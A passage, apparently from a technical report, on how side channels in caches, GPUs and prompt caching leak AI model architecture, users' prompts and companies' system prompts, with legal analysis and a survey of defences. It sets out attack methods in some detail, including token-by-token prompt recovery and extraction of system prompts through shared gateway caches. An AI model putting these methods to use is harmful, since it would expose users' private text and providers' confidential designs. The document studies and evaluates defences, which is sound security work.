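| No attack | more than 5.4 × 10¹² | more than 6 × 10⁴⁶ |
| OpenBLAS, either technique | 16 | 512 |
| MKL, Flush+Reload | 64 | 6,144 |
| MKL, Prime+Probe | 1,936 | 5.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Intel doesn't publish MKL's source code, but Yan and colleagues worked out its block sizes by running it on matrices of gradually increasing size. Keeping a library's source closed is therefore weak protection if the observer can get a copy. MKL's simpler loop for small matrices did hinder them, because they couldn't track it with Prime+Probe. This limitation makes the last row important, because most cloud companies have turned off the memory sharing between customers that Flush+Reload needs.

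Even with a short list of candidates, the attacker still has to train each one to see which performs like the original. Yan and colleagues assumed that training each network takes two GPU-days at $3 an hour. At that rate, training 16 candidates costs about $2,000, and training 6,144 costs more than $884,000.

The original experiments ran on a four-core workstation, with the observer and the neural network under the same operating system. They show that the method works, but not how often it would succeed on a busy cloud server.

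### Following the framework instead of the arithmetic

In *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Davinroy and colleagues (2018) used a Flush+Reload attack called DeepRecon to monitor calls to higher-level functions in TensorFlow, a framework for building neural networks. TensorFlow calls a different function for each kind of layer, so the order of the calls gives the order of the layers. The observer needs only one run of the network and doesn't have to send the network any input.

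The attack reveals the number, type and order of layers but not their sizes. Lou, Guo and colleagues (2021) call it coarse-grained for this reason in *Ownership Verification of DNN Architectures via Hardware Cache Side Channels*. They built on Cache Telepathy instead, with the unusual aim of helping a company check whether a rival's product contains a copy of the company's architecture.

Cache Telepathy needs the matrix multiplications to run on the CPU, but according to Hong and colleagues, DeepRecon works even if a GPU does the arithmetic, because the framework's own functions still run on the CPU. The observer must run a program on the same host and share the same copy of the framework.

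Attacks on CPUs continue to improve. *ZKCache* (Deng, Liu et al., November 2026) targets services that produce zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company show a customer that it ran a particular model correctly without revealing the model. The proof itself does not reveal the model, but the software that generates it accesses memory in patterns that depend on the architecture. Using only Prime+Probe and a single recording of each run, the attack correctly identified 98.6% of layer types and 93.2% of settings such as filter sizes and numbers of channels. For ResNet-18, it reconstructed the complete sequence of layers and connections in 50 of 60 trials.

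These numbers depend on extensive preparation. Deng and colleagues first recorded 60 runs of each layer configuration on the same proving system and hardware as the target. The recordings excluded the two target networks, but 92% to 97% of the targets' layers had a configuration that also appeared in the recordings. A proprietary model with unusual layers would be harder to reconstruct. Consistency rules had helped in Cache Telepathy, and here they raised accuracy on layer types from 86.7% to 98.6%.

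### Watching one GPU from another

GPUs have their own caches, including a large one called L2 that all of a chip's processing units share. *Spy in the GPU-box* (Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues, 2022) showed that a program can monitor a GPU's L2 cache without running on that GPU. The experiments used an Nvidia DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs connected by fast links. When a program on one GPU reads memory that belongs to another, the data goes into the L2 cache of the GPU that owns the memory. The observer can therefore reserve memory on the target GPU and use Prime+Probe from another GPU, filling parts of the target's L2 cache remotely.

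The target was a small network with a single hidden layer, which the researchers trained to recognise handwritten digits. They tried four sizes of hidden layer, monitored 1,024 cache sets, and counted how often the observer's data had disappeared:

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Average number of cache misses |
|---|---|
| 64 | 5,653 |
| 128 | 6,846 |
| 256 | 8,744 |
| 512 | 10,197 |

The averages differ enough to suggest that an observer could tell the four sizes apart. But Dutta and colleagues didn't report how often a guess based on one run would be correct, or how much the counts varied between runs. Their 99.91% accuracy figure comes from a different experiment, in which they identified which of six applications was running. They describe the neuron test as preliminary and ran it on a quiet machine.

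This experiment also differs greatly from an attack on a deployed language model. The observer had to choose among four known sizes for one layer, and the network was being trained, not answering requests. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, each with a feed-forward part 14,336 numbers wide, 28 times the width of the largest layer in the test.

Other signals on a shared GPU also reveal information about layers. The survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes an attack called Leaky DNN on GPUs that switch rapidly between customers' programs. Delays at each switch revealed the types and order of a network's layers.

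### What leaks between partitions of a GPU

Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature can split newer data-centre GPUs into as many as seven instances. Each instance gets its own processing units, memory and part of the L2 cache. Programs in different instances share no cache sets, so Prime+Probe can't work between them.

In *Behind Bars* (USENIX Security 2026), Gu, Levine and colleagues confirmed this on an H100 but found another leak. GPUs use commands called memory barriers to make memory operations finish in the right order. A barrier in one instance slightly slows a certain kind of read in all the others. Programs trigger barriers whenever they launch a kernel, a small program that does one step of the computation, such as a matrix multiplication. An observer in another instance can therefore detect the timing of a model's kernel launches.

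The team recorded this rhythm 300 times for each of 20 public language models and trained a classifier to tell the models apart. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false identifications, was 94.28%. The team also used the recordings to measure answer length. For GPT-Neo 1.3B answers of 30 to 100 tokens, they determined the exact number of tokens 97.4% of the time.

The attack recognises models that the observer has already recorded, but it did not measure an unknown model's width or depth. If a company secretly runs a public model under its own brand, recognising that model would reveal the whole design, since the details are already published. A model that only its developer has would match none of the recordings.

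Measuring depth this way would probably require a sharper signal. GPT-Neo 1.3B launches about 19,000 kernels to answer one prompt, and the observer took 15,000 samples in a three-second recording. That averages more than one launch per sample, which is too many to count layer by layer.

The attack worked on the H100 and H200 but not on the older A30 and A100, where kernel launches don't trigger barriers. The team assumed that the model handled one request at a time. They consider this realistic for lightly used, partitioned GPUs, but they expect large services to batch requests and use MIG less often.

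### Why recent attacks on language models target text

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) is the closest anyone has come to recovering a Transformer's dimensions on a shared GPU, though it used power and temperature readings rather than a cache. Nvidia's standard tools show these readings to ordinary users. The sensors measure the whole physical chip, so a customer with one partition also sees the effects of other customers' work. A classifier identified the number of layers and attention heads from two-minute recordings with 100% accuracy, but it only had to choose among configurations in its training data, and the models were small by current standards. Nvidia responded that operators should switch off these readings for sensitive work.

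The cache attacks of 2025 and 2026 on language models aim to recover text rather than layer dimensions. *I Know What You Said* (2025) describes a program that reconstructs a user's conversation with a model running on the same computer. When a model reads or writes a token, it looks up that token's vector in a table, and the lookup leaves a trace in the CPU's cache. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) reconstructs a local model's answers from cache traces. It notes that the table lookups don't leak this way when the whole model fits in GPU memory.

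Other attacks use the shortcuts that make large models efficient. In a mixture-of-experts model, the text determines which subnetworks process each token. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tracked these choices and reconstructed 92.8% of a model's responses. *SparLeak* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to sparse attention, which reads different parts of the KV cache depending on the text, and recovered 87.3% of the response tokens.

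All of these attacks require the observer to know the model's design beforehand. MoEcho and SparLeak both begin with a training phase in which the observer links known texts to the traces they produce. The attacks harm users rather than revealing the architecture, which the attacker already knows.

Even so, some of the same traces could reveal dimensions. *SLAC* (2026) exploits a cache that the CPU and GPU share on Apple's chips. In TinyLlama, a small open model, the vector for one token takes up 4 KB, or 32 cache lines of 128 bytes. At 2 bytes per number, the vector holds 2,048 numbers, which is the model's width. An observer who didn't know the width could in principle work it out by counting the lines that one lookup touches. *SLAC* uses the figure only as an input for recovering text. No published attack from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a shared cache to measure the width or depth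 of an unknown language model.

### How far this reaches large providers

The main obstacle for an attacker is getting a program onto the right machine. Yan and colleagues pointed out that services such as Amazon SageMaker let customers upload their own code, which could run on the same processor as someone else's model. Customers of a chat model's API can send only prompts, so an attacker would have to rent a machine from the same cloud company and hope to share hardware with the model.

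Attacks through a shared processor cache are possible in some clouds. *CloakLM* (2026) cites *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Morrison and colleagues, 2024). But a large language model leaves little room for other customers on the same machine. At 2 bytes per weight, the weights of Llama 3 405B alone take up 810 GB, more than ten 80 GB H100s can hold. A provider that runs models of this size has good reason to reserve whole machines for them.

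Large matrices would also be harder to measure, because providers often split them across several GPUs and someone watching a single GPU would measure only its share. A matrix with 16,384 columns would appear to have 2,048 if eight GPUs divided it equally. Processing requests in batches offers limited protection, because extra requests add rows to the input matrix but don't change the dimensions of the weight matrix.

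Attackers would also need to know the software. Cache Telepathy and DeepRecon relied on libraries that anyone could download, and *ZKCache* on two open-source proving systems. Attackers could not study in the same way GPU code that a large provider writes itself and never releases. Remote methods based on output probabilities and response times are therefore a more realistic threat to the biggest models, even though they reveal less detail.

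Sharing is more common elsewhere. A smaller company may run its own model on part of a rented GPU while other customers use the rest. If the cloud company doesn't partition the GPU, the customers' programs can share its caches directly, as Chen and colleagues assume.

Phones, laptops and other edge devices are also exposed, because proprietary models on them run alongside programs that the model's developer doesn't control. Hong and colleagues give the example of antivirus software that contains a neural network. An attacker persuades the user to install a browser extension that monitors the cache while the antivirus software runs. The attacker then trains a similar network and uses it to design malware that the antivirus software won't detect.

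Co-location is easiest when a provider delivers its model to a customer's own servers, because the customer can run any program next to the model. Encryption and secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, can keep the customer from reading the model's files and memory directly. However, Lou and colleagues propose using cache traces to inspect a model inside an enclave. They want to help owners find stolen copies, but a customer could use the same approach to learn a legitimate model's architecture.

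## Why the loss falls on the provider and not on users

The changed-ending test for a decoder-only model needs only a customer's own prompts and cache entries, so only the provider stands to lose from it.

An attacker can read another user's prompt only by sending a guess that matches an entry the victim created, which requires the two to share a cache. Gu and colleagues point out that per-user caching completely prevents leaks of users' prompts but still allows the architecture test. They leave the provider to decide how much of that remaining risk to accept.

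| What leaks | Who loses | Whose cache entries the attacker needs | Does cache isolation stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user's prompt | The user | The user's | Yes |
| A company's system prompt | The company, as a customer | The company's | Yes |
| Whether the model is decoder-only | The provider | Only the attacker's own | No |
| Width, depth and type of attention | The provider | None, or only the attacker's own | No |

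### How hard it is to read another user's prompt

An attacker who shares a cache with the victim can confirm a guess about a prompt fairly easily, but recovering an unknown prompt is much harder. The attacker has to start from a known beginning, try possible next tokens one by one, keep the one that produces a longer match, and repeat.

Gu and colleagues tried to recover prompts one token at a time in 2024 and could not make it practical. One extra cached token shortens the response by too little to detect reliably, and one wrong token makes every later guess miss. Repeating a measurement is difficult because each guess enters the cache, so the next attempt may hit the attacker's own entry. An earlier attack that they discuss did recover prompts, but only in a simulation without network delay, where the attacker could clear the cache and knew what kinds of prompts to expect. Even then, it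 needed an average of more than 200 measurements per token.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found a way to distinguish the victim's cache entries from the attacker's own. They read the cached-token counts instead of timing the responses, and tested every candidate token in two nearly identical contexts. The attacker had written to both contexts but the victim had written to only one, so any difference between the counts had to come from the victim's entry. They then repeated the procedure without the victim to check that the difference disappeared. The method recovered eight tokens in a row on one commercial route.

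The researchers deliberately chose an easy target. The victim was a second account they controlled, and each of the eight positions held one of four words that the attacker knew in advance. That leaves 4⁸ = 65,536 possible secrets, or 16 bits. In a real prompt, the next token could be any of the many thousands in the model's vocabulary, although most would be unlikely.

### How gateways can undo cache isolation

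The largest providers now keep each organisation's cache separate, but many customers reach them through a gateway such as OpenRouter, which forwards its customers' requests to a model provider and pays the bill. If the gateway uses one set of credentials for everyone, the provider treats the gateway's customers as one organisation and lets them share a cache.

Fahey tested cache sharing with two separate OpenRouter accounts. At Groq, usage data showed that the second account got cache hits on the first account's prompts in 100% of the tests. At OpenAI the rate was 4.8%. Fireworks returned no cached-token counts in these tests, but its response times indicated sharing, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. The sharing disappeared when each account supplied its own credentials for the provider.

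Sun and colleagues traced the cause with a test of four requests from two customers, whom they call Alice and Bob. Alice sends a new, long prompt. Bob sends the same prompt, Alice repeats it, and Bob finally sends an unrelated one. When the two customers shared one OpenAI credential, all five open-source gateways in the experiment produced the same cached-token counts:

**0, 1,408, 1,408, 0**

The second number is the privacy leak, because Bob has read from an entry that Alice created. For two of the gateways, the team then gave Alice and Bob separate credentials and ran the test again:

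**0, 0, 1,408, 0**

Bob's hit has gone, but Alice still hits her own entry. That is all she needs for the changed-ending test.

None of the five gateways chooses a credential by customer unless the operator configures it to. Sun and colleagues also tested closed chat models that were popular on OpenRouter in one week of summer 2026. Of the 28 models in the group, 12 showed sharing between accounts on at least one route, and those 12 carried 33.7% of the group's tokens. One model showed no sharing on the route tested, 11 gave inconclusive results and four were not tested, so the true share could be higher.

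Separate credentials alone can't solve the problem for a large gateway. On its own service, Anthropic allows an organisation only 100 workspaces, and OpenAI doesn't sell extra organisations through self-service. If a gateway has more than a hundred customers, some of them therefore have to share a cache unless the gateway also passes the provider an identifier for each customer. Such identifiers worked at one provider, which the paper does not name. Two customers using the same credential shared a cache in five out of five trials when their identifiers matched, and in none when their identifiers differed.

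### When the prompt belongs to a business

A business that builds a product on someone else's model usually puts its own instructions in a system prompt, which can be valuable company property. Fahey warns that an attacker who reconstructed the prompt could learn proprietary instructions, confidential business logic or how the product retrieves documents.

Sun and colleagues examined 17 publicly known prompt beginnings from the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and found that each contains at least 1,559 tokens that anyone can reproduce exactly. That exceeds the minimum length for caching on many models, so an attacker already has a long enough prefix before the private part begins. A cache hit on a known system prompt shows that some customer in the shared cache uses it, but not which one.

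A stolen system prompt is both an intellectual-property loss and a prompt leak. To steal it, the attacker has to hit a cache entry that the business created, so cache isolation stops the theft.

### Whether architecture counts as a trade secret

A company can patent an invention only by publishing how it works. Many AI companies instead keep their designs secret and rely on trade-secret law if someone takes them. Lawyers cited in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say trade-secret lawsuits have become popular partly because AI technology has few other legal protections.

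US trade secret law is in Title 18 of the U.S. Code, which the Defend Trade Secrets Act amended in 2016 to let owners sue for damages in federal court. Technical information qualifies as a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. The European definition is similar. As summarized by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, it requires that the information have commercial value because it is secret and that the owner have taken reasonable steps to protect that secrecy.

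Some facts about a model meet these conditions better than others. It is hardly a secret that a chat model is decoder-only. The exact depth and width of an unpublished model are much better candidates. The architecture of text-embedding-3-small falls in between. OpenAI had not published it, but a test costing less than a dollar could reveal it, so a court might decide that anyone could readily find it out. Providers would then have the least legal protection for the facts that are easiest to extract.

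Even a valid trade secret protects its owner only against improper ways of getting it. The U.S. Code lists theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaking or inducing someone to break a duty of secrecy. It expressly excludes reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by studying it) and independent derivation. Paying for a service and timing its responses to ordinary requests looks a lot like reverse engineering.

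The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) takes much the same position. Its introductory text calls reverse engineering of a lawfully acquired product a lawful way to obtain information, unless the parties have agreed otherwise by contract, and adds that the law can limit such contracts. This wording fits a hosted model less well than a machine that a buyer can take apart. A customer of an AI service acquires only the use of the model, and it is unclear whether a court would treat use the same way as acquisition.

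### What contract terms add

A provider can try to forbid by contract what trade-secret law permits. In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler notes that OpenAI's terms ban using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models" and that Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. These terms target distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers.

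A timing test doesn't fit that description well. Epoch AI asked each model to answer only "OK" and had no use for the answer. A term that forbids customers to reverse engineer the service would cover such a test more directly than a term about using outputs. In Europe, it could also remove the directive's protection for reverse engineering, if the law allows the term.

Tishler considers it unsettled in US law whether breaking a provider's terms turns reverse engineering into misappropriation. Improper means under the statute include breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, but a customer who promises not to probe a service hasn't necessarily taken on that duty. The provider could still close the account or sue for breach of contract.

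The scale of the measurement might also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), which Tishler discusses, the defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes in four days from a public website. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up an individual quote, because no person could have collected so many by hand. The tests of model architecture differ enormously in size:

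| Test | Requests |
|---|---|
| Changed-ending test with cached-token counts | 2 |
| Epoch AI's timing of one model | 30 to 112 |
| Timing test on text-embedding-3-small, with 25 priming requests per hit | 6,750 |
| NightVision, median budget | about 10 billion |

*Compulife* gives a provider little help against the smallest of these tests, because a person could type it out. The case fits NightVision much better, but the comparison still has limits. The bot in *Compulife* copied parts of a database, while NightVision estimates a number that none of the responses contains.

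### What courts have decided

In the lawsuit closest to these questions, OpenEvidence, which offers an AI tool for medical professionals, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a legal guide, reports that OpenEvidence accused Pathway of extracting its system prompt, one of its "crown jewels", by sending the model manipulative instructions. In June 2025 Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing, according to JD Supra, that prompting a model through a public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

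Lawyers could argue both for and against treating a model's architecture as a trade secret. Bloomberg Government's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* notes that the law doesn't protect readily accessible information or stop competitors from reverse engineering an available product. But Gershenson and Pope (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, draw a parallel with ordinary software, whose source code can remain a trade secret after a company releases the compiled program, even though every customer can see what the program does. An AI provider could make the same argument about its architecture.

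OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August 2025, but the case ended without a decision on the merits. Its dispute with another company, Doximity, involved claims of corporate espionage and ended in a settlement (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*, October 2026).

A better-known case did produce a ruling, but it concerned hiring. In June 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit against OpenAI for the second time. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), xAI had accused OpenAI of hiring its employees and encouraging them to bring confidential information. The judge held that asking new employees about past work is not the same as encouraging them to steal secrets.

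None of these cases concerns timing. As of 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision that directly addressed extracting a model's capabilities through its public interface. No court appears to have ruled on whether customers may infer a model's architecture from response times or usage counts, so a provider that relies on the law to stop them takes a considerable risk.

A provider that wins a trade-secret suit might not recover much money. A US court can award the provider's actual loss and the other side's unjust gain, or a reasonable royalty instead. It can add up to twice that amount if the taking was wilful and malicious. The provider would still have to show what knowing the number of layers was worth to a competitor.

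### What a rival could do with the information

A rival might benefit most from learning that an unusual design works at all. Companies test many ideas on small models, and some of those ideas fail at full size. A rival who learned that a leading model handles long prompts with little full attention would know that the approach can succeed, and could spend more on researching it. Epoch AI's timings suggest that Claude Sonnet 5 works this way, but they don't identify the kind of attention it uses, so the rival would still have to find a design that works.

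A competitor can also use a model's architecture to estimate the provider's costs. The number of weights a model uses for each token largely determines how much computing it needs, and a competitor could compare the resulting cost with the public price. Finlayson and colleagues estimated this number for gpt-3.5-turbo from their guess that its width was 4,096. They inferred that it probably used about 7 billion weights per token, since most known models of that width do, but added that the total number of weights could be much higher if the model was a mixture of experts.

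Errors in the size make these cost estimates very rough. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million tokens and spends $1, for a margin of 50%. NightVision reports an average size error of 53% for models above 3 billion weights. If cost is proportional to size, a competitor that overestimates the size by 53% will put the cost at $1.53 and the margin at about 24%. An underestimate of 53% would put the cost at $0.47 and the margin at about 77%. The competitor could not tell whether there was much room to undercut the provider's price. Mistakes about the chips, the batch size or the mixture of experts would widen the range further.

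Knowing a model's architecture can also help an attacker carry out later attacks, such as reconstructing users' text on shared hardware. A leak that at first harms only the provider could therefore harm users indirectly, though this is a distant risk for large hosted models.

However, much of the information is already available from published architectures. DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi, publish the architecture of models that are only some months behind the best closed ones. A company that wants a good design can copy one of theirs without measurement error. From a closed model's width, it would mainly learn which of the familiar options a competitor chose.

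The weights are far harder to replace than the architecture. About a dozen numbers describe the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B, while its 8 billion weights had to be produced by training. Finlayson and colleagues argue that learning a model's width doesn't let a competitor fully recover even the final matrix or improve its own model. Training data and the methods for using it are also hard to replace, and response times don't reveal them.

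Competitors' behaviour also suggests that they want a model's abilities more than its architecture. According to Tishler, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, allegedly to copy its skill at reasoning, coding and acting as an agent. This kind of copying, called distillation, doesn't require knowing the original model's design, since the copy can have a different one.

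A single coarse fact about a conventional model is therefore probably worth little. The loss would be more serious if the provider's advantage lay in an unusual architecture, or if someone combined several measurements into a detailed, accurate description of the model. Nobody has yet published such a description of a leading proprietary model based on outside measurements.

### The case for letting customers measure

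Finlayson and colleagues think providers should consider leaving some of these leaks open, because customers can use them to check what they are buying. A model's image, their term for the range of outputs its final matrix allows, works as a signature because retraining that matrix changes the image.

Researchers compared outputs with the images of saved versions of Pythia-70m, a small open model, from different points in its training. An output from step 120,000 fitted only that version's image, not even those of the versions saved just before and after it. A customer could use the same comparison to learn what a provider has changed. If the outputs change but the image stays the same, the provider has probably altered a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has retrained the final matrix.

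The method could also expose a company that rebrands an open model and sells it in breach of its licence. A hidden prompt would not disguise the model, but a little further training would.

Collecting full outputs has become much harder since 2024, but auditors can still learn something from partial ones. In *What Can Passive API Access Verify About Model Provenance?*, Kim and Lee used only one log probability per token to detect whether a service runs a descendant of a known model. They tested 182 variants from six families. A true descendant scored higher than a related non-descendant 85% to 100% of the time, depending on the test. The method could not identify which descendant the service was running, so Kim and Lee recommend it for screening and not as proof.

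Response times are weaker evidence that a model has changed. A customer could have told GPT-6.1 Sol from GPT-6 Sol by their timing curves even if OpenAI had kept the same name. But changes to the serving system can also alter the curve, and customers have no particular right to an explanation of those changes.

Customers need to know whether the model has changed, but a provider can reasonably answer the accountability argument by saying that they can learn this from dated version names, published change notes or an outside auditor who promises confidentiality. These methods don't require telling competitors how wide the model is, whereas the signature reveals the width to anyone who has the model's image and counts its dimensions. When OpenAI and Google restricted logit bias in 2024, they made both the audit and the attack harder.

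But version names and change notes are the provider's own statements. A customer who suspects an unannounced change wants evidence that doesn't depend on the provider's word, and a confidential audit covers only what the provider agrees to show.

The customers' case is stronger for caches, because the signals that reveal architecture also let users check their privacy. Gu and colleagues used response times to find caches shared between strangers, and cached-token counts to confirm DeepSeek's statement that it keeps each user's cache separate. The gateway audits relied mainly on the same counts. If a provider hid both signals to protect its architecture, customers would have no comparable way to check from outside whether their prompts were kept separate from other users' prompts.

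## What each defence removes and what it costs

No single defence prevents every leak of information about a model's architecture. Most published defences are designed to prevent the theft of users' prompts, and a method that does this with little overhead may not hide the architecture at all.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache isolation | Reading other customers' prompts | Every architecture test | Provider and customers, through less reuse |
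| Switching caching off | Changed-ending test | Long-prompt timing, log probabilities | Customers in price and speed, provider in machines |
| Delaying hits | Changed-ending test, if prices and counts also hide the hit | Long-prompt timing, log probabilities | Customers |
| Random delay | Nothing completely | Every test, at a higher price | All customers, in speed |
| Hidden usage counts | Two-request version of the changed-ending test | The timed version | Customers, who can't check their bills |
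| Limits on log probabilities | Direct estimates of width | Cache and timing tests | Customers who use the probabilities |
| Partitioned or dedicated machines | Some or all measurements by co-located tenants | Every remote test | Whoever rents the hardware |

### Cache isolation

vLLM stores the KV cache in blocks of 16 tokens and finds each block by a key, which is a hash of the block's tokens and the previous block's key. An operator can add a salt, an extra string that goes into the first key. Two requests with different salts then have different keys for every block, so neither can reuse the other's work even if the prompts are identical. vLLM introduced the salt after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, a registered vulnerability about timing leaks from shared caches, according to *CacheSolidarity*. By default, vLLM doesn't isolate users at all.

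Giving each customer a separate salt stops customers from probing each other's prompts. The changed-ending test still works, because both of the tester's requests carry the same salt. A fresh salt for every request would stop this test, but it would effectively switch prompt caching off.

Application developers can get a similar effect without changing the server. NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* recommends putting a hard-to-guess session identifier right after the system prompt. Sessions can then share the system prompt's cache entry but nothing after it.

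The performance lost to isolation depends on how often different customers send the same text. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small because two users rarely send prompts with the same long beginning. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* that the amount of shared text varies widely. The reuse rate was 31% within users and 9% between them in a set of multi-turn chats, but zero within users and 63% between them in a set of task prompts. Isolating users raised the time to first token (TTFT) by 2.3% to 8.9% for Llama-2-13B and by 8.3% to 38.9% for Llama-2-70B.

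Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, measured how much throughput a provider loses by isolating caches by account. Isolation kept 94.5% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing when customers mostly reused their own text, but only 80.2% when more of the reuse came from documents common to several accounts.

Two systems isolate only part of the cache to recover some of this loss. CacheSolidarity, first called PrefixWall, labels each block with the user who created it. When a second user hits the block, the system flags it, and other users can no longer reuse the owner's text beyond that point. CacheSolidarity had up to 70% more cache reuse and up to 30% lower latency than full isolation, and its checks took 0.007 milliseconds per request. Its average performance stayed within 5% to 10% of unrestricted caching.

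However, this defence still lets the first stranger to guess a prompt correctly get a hit, because nothing has flagged the block yet. Sun and Xiao point out that a thief needs only this first guess, since sending it puts the guessed prompt in the cache and spoils any later attempt.

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, examines the text instead. Every new block starts as private and becomes shareable only if pattern rules, a small language model and, in doubtful cases, the main model find nothing sensitive in it. SafeKV cut the extra delay from isolation by up to 40.58% and raised throughput by up to 2.66 times. The CacheSolidarity paper rebuilt SafeKV from its published description and got weaker results, mainly because the small model competed with the main one for the same GPU. When the small model had its own GPU, SafeKV's results came much closer to CacheSolidarity's.

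The salt, CacheSolidarity and SafeKV exist only to protect privacy. All three let users hit their own entries, which is all a tester needs.

### Switching caching off

Gu and colleagues call this the strongest remedy for leaks that need only the tester's own cache entries. It is also expensive for customers. If w is the price of writing a prefix to the cache and r the price of reading it, both as multiples of the ordinary input price, then N requests with the same prefix cost:

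**with caching: w + (N − 1) × r**

**without caching: N**

OpenAI charges 1.25 for a write with the shortest lifetime and 0.1 for a read on most models since GPT-5.6. One write and nine full reads therefore cost 1.25 + 9 × 0.1 = 2.15 times the price of processing the prefix once. Without caching, the ten requests cost 10 times that price. The difference is larger for models with cheaper reads:

| Models | Read price | Ten requests with caching | Increase without caching |
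|---|---|---|---|
| Most OpenAI models since GPT-5.6 | 0.1 | 2.15 | 4.7 times |
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol and Terra | 0.05 | 1.70 | 5.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.025 | 1.475 | 6.8 times |

At Anthropic's price of $8 per million input tokens for Fable 5.2, sending the same 100,000-token prefix in ten requests costs $1.18 with caching and $8.00 without, if all ten arrive before the cache entry expires. These figures exclude the new text in each request and the output, which cost the same either way. A prefix sent only once is cheaper without caching, because caching it costs 1.25 times the normal input price.

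These are customer prices, not the provider's own costs. Sun and Xiao's simulation in *Isonomy* gives a rough idea of those costs. It modelled a large cluster in which 76% of prompt tokens repeated text the cluster had already processed. With unrestricted sharing, each machine handled 2.08 to 2.17 times as many prompts as it did without reuse. A provider with similar traffic would therefore need about twice as many prefill machines if it gave up caching. The simulation used an 8-billion-weight model and synthetic requests, so the ratio for a large commercial service could be quite different.

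Customers can already opt out of caching for their own requests. On OpenAI's newer models, they do this by choosing the explicit mode and marking no reuse points. This doesn't protect OpenAI's architecture, since a tester would leave caching on.

Switching caching off for everyone stops the changed-ending test but not the long-prompt timings, because prefill on a prompt that nobody has sent before takes as long with a cache as without one. Epoch AI used a cached prefix only to steady its measurements. Without the prefix, the typical deviation for Claude Sonnet 5 was 2.3 times as large at 100,000 tokens and 3.3 times as large at 250,000. The number of measurements needed for a given precision grows with the square of the noise, so a tester would need roughly 5 to 11 times as many. Epoch AI timed Sonnet 5 with 112 requests, so the extra measurements would be a nuisance but hardly an obstacle.

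### Delaying hits to look like misses

Suppose the first token takes 1.2 seconds on a cache miss and 0.3 seconds on a hit. On a hit, the provider can hold the finished token for 0.9 seconds before sending it. The chip does other work in the meantime, so the provider still saves computation, but the customer no longer gets a faster response.

Predicting how long a hit would have taken as a miss is hard because a hit usually goes to the machine that holds the stored prefix, but a miss might have gone to another machine with a shorter queue. Isonomy, which Sun and Xiao built on vLLM, first works out where the request would have gone as a miss. It then predicts from that machine's queue when the first token would have been ready, and adds a small random margin to cover prediction errors.

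In tests on eight machines, delaying hits made the median hit arrive 0.28 seconds later than with ordinary caching, while the median miss arrived at the same time. Sun and Xiao measured secrecy by a guesser's advantage, which is 0 for someone who does no better than chance at telling whether a request hit and 1 for someone who is always right. The advantage fell from as much as 0.98 to at most 0.07. Delaying hits can also reduce throughput less than isolating caches by account does. On two machines, the system kept 98.4% of the throughput of unrestricted sharing on one workload, compared with 94.5% for isolation, and 97.7% on another, compared with 80.2%.

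Isonomy is also designed for privacy, but its default setting would hide even a tester's own cache hits, because it treats every request as unrelated to the others. Customers can override this by grouping requests, which makes hits within the group fast again. A provider would have to remove that option to protect its architecture, and users would then wait longer for each reply in a long conversation.

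The delay is useless if a discount on the bill or a count of cached tokens reveals the cache hit. Isonomy therefore reports no cached tokens for a hidden hit and charges the full price, which for Fable 5.2 is 40 times the price of a cache read. A provider could pass on some of its savings by lowering the input price for everyone, but customers would no longer have a reason to arrange their prompts for reuse.

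Rate limits can also reveal a hit. Anthropic's cache hits don't count against a customer's limit, so a tester could keep sending prompts with the same prefix and see how many the service accepts. OpenAI counts cached tokens in full. The output may be another clue, since OpenAI's embeddings differed slightly between hits and misses in the 2024 audit. Sun and Xiao do not cover these numerical differences.

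A cache hit also shortens the wait for requests queued behind it. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao (2026) queued 16 requests behind one that hit 1,024 cached tokens, and all 16 finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier than they did behind a miss. An attacker can therefore send a guess followed by a burst of short requests and time only the short ones. This attack defeated defences that delayed only the hit, with an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 from a single attempt.

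That result comes from laboratory setups where the attacker's requests shared a queue. *Isonomy*, by the same two researchers, tested for the effect at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by sending a very long prompt and timing short requests around it. The long prompt had no detectable effect on the short requests' times. On services of that size, delaying only the cache hits may be enough.

### Random delay

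A random delay affects hits and misses equally, so the average difference between them stays the same. A tester who takes enough measurements can still find it. For a one-sided test at the 5% level that detects a real difference 80% of the time, the number of measurements needed in each group is about:

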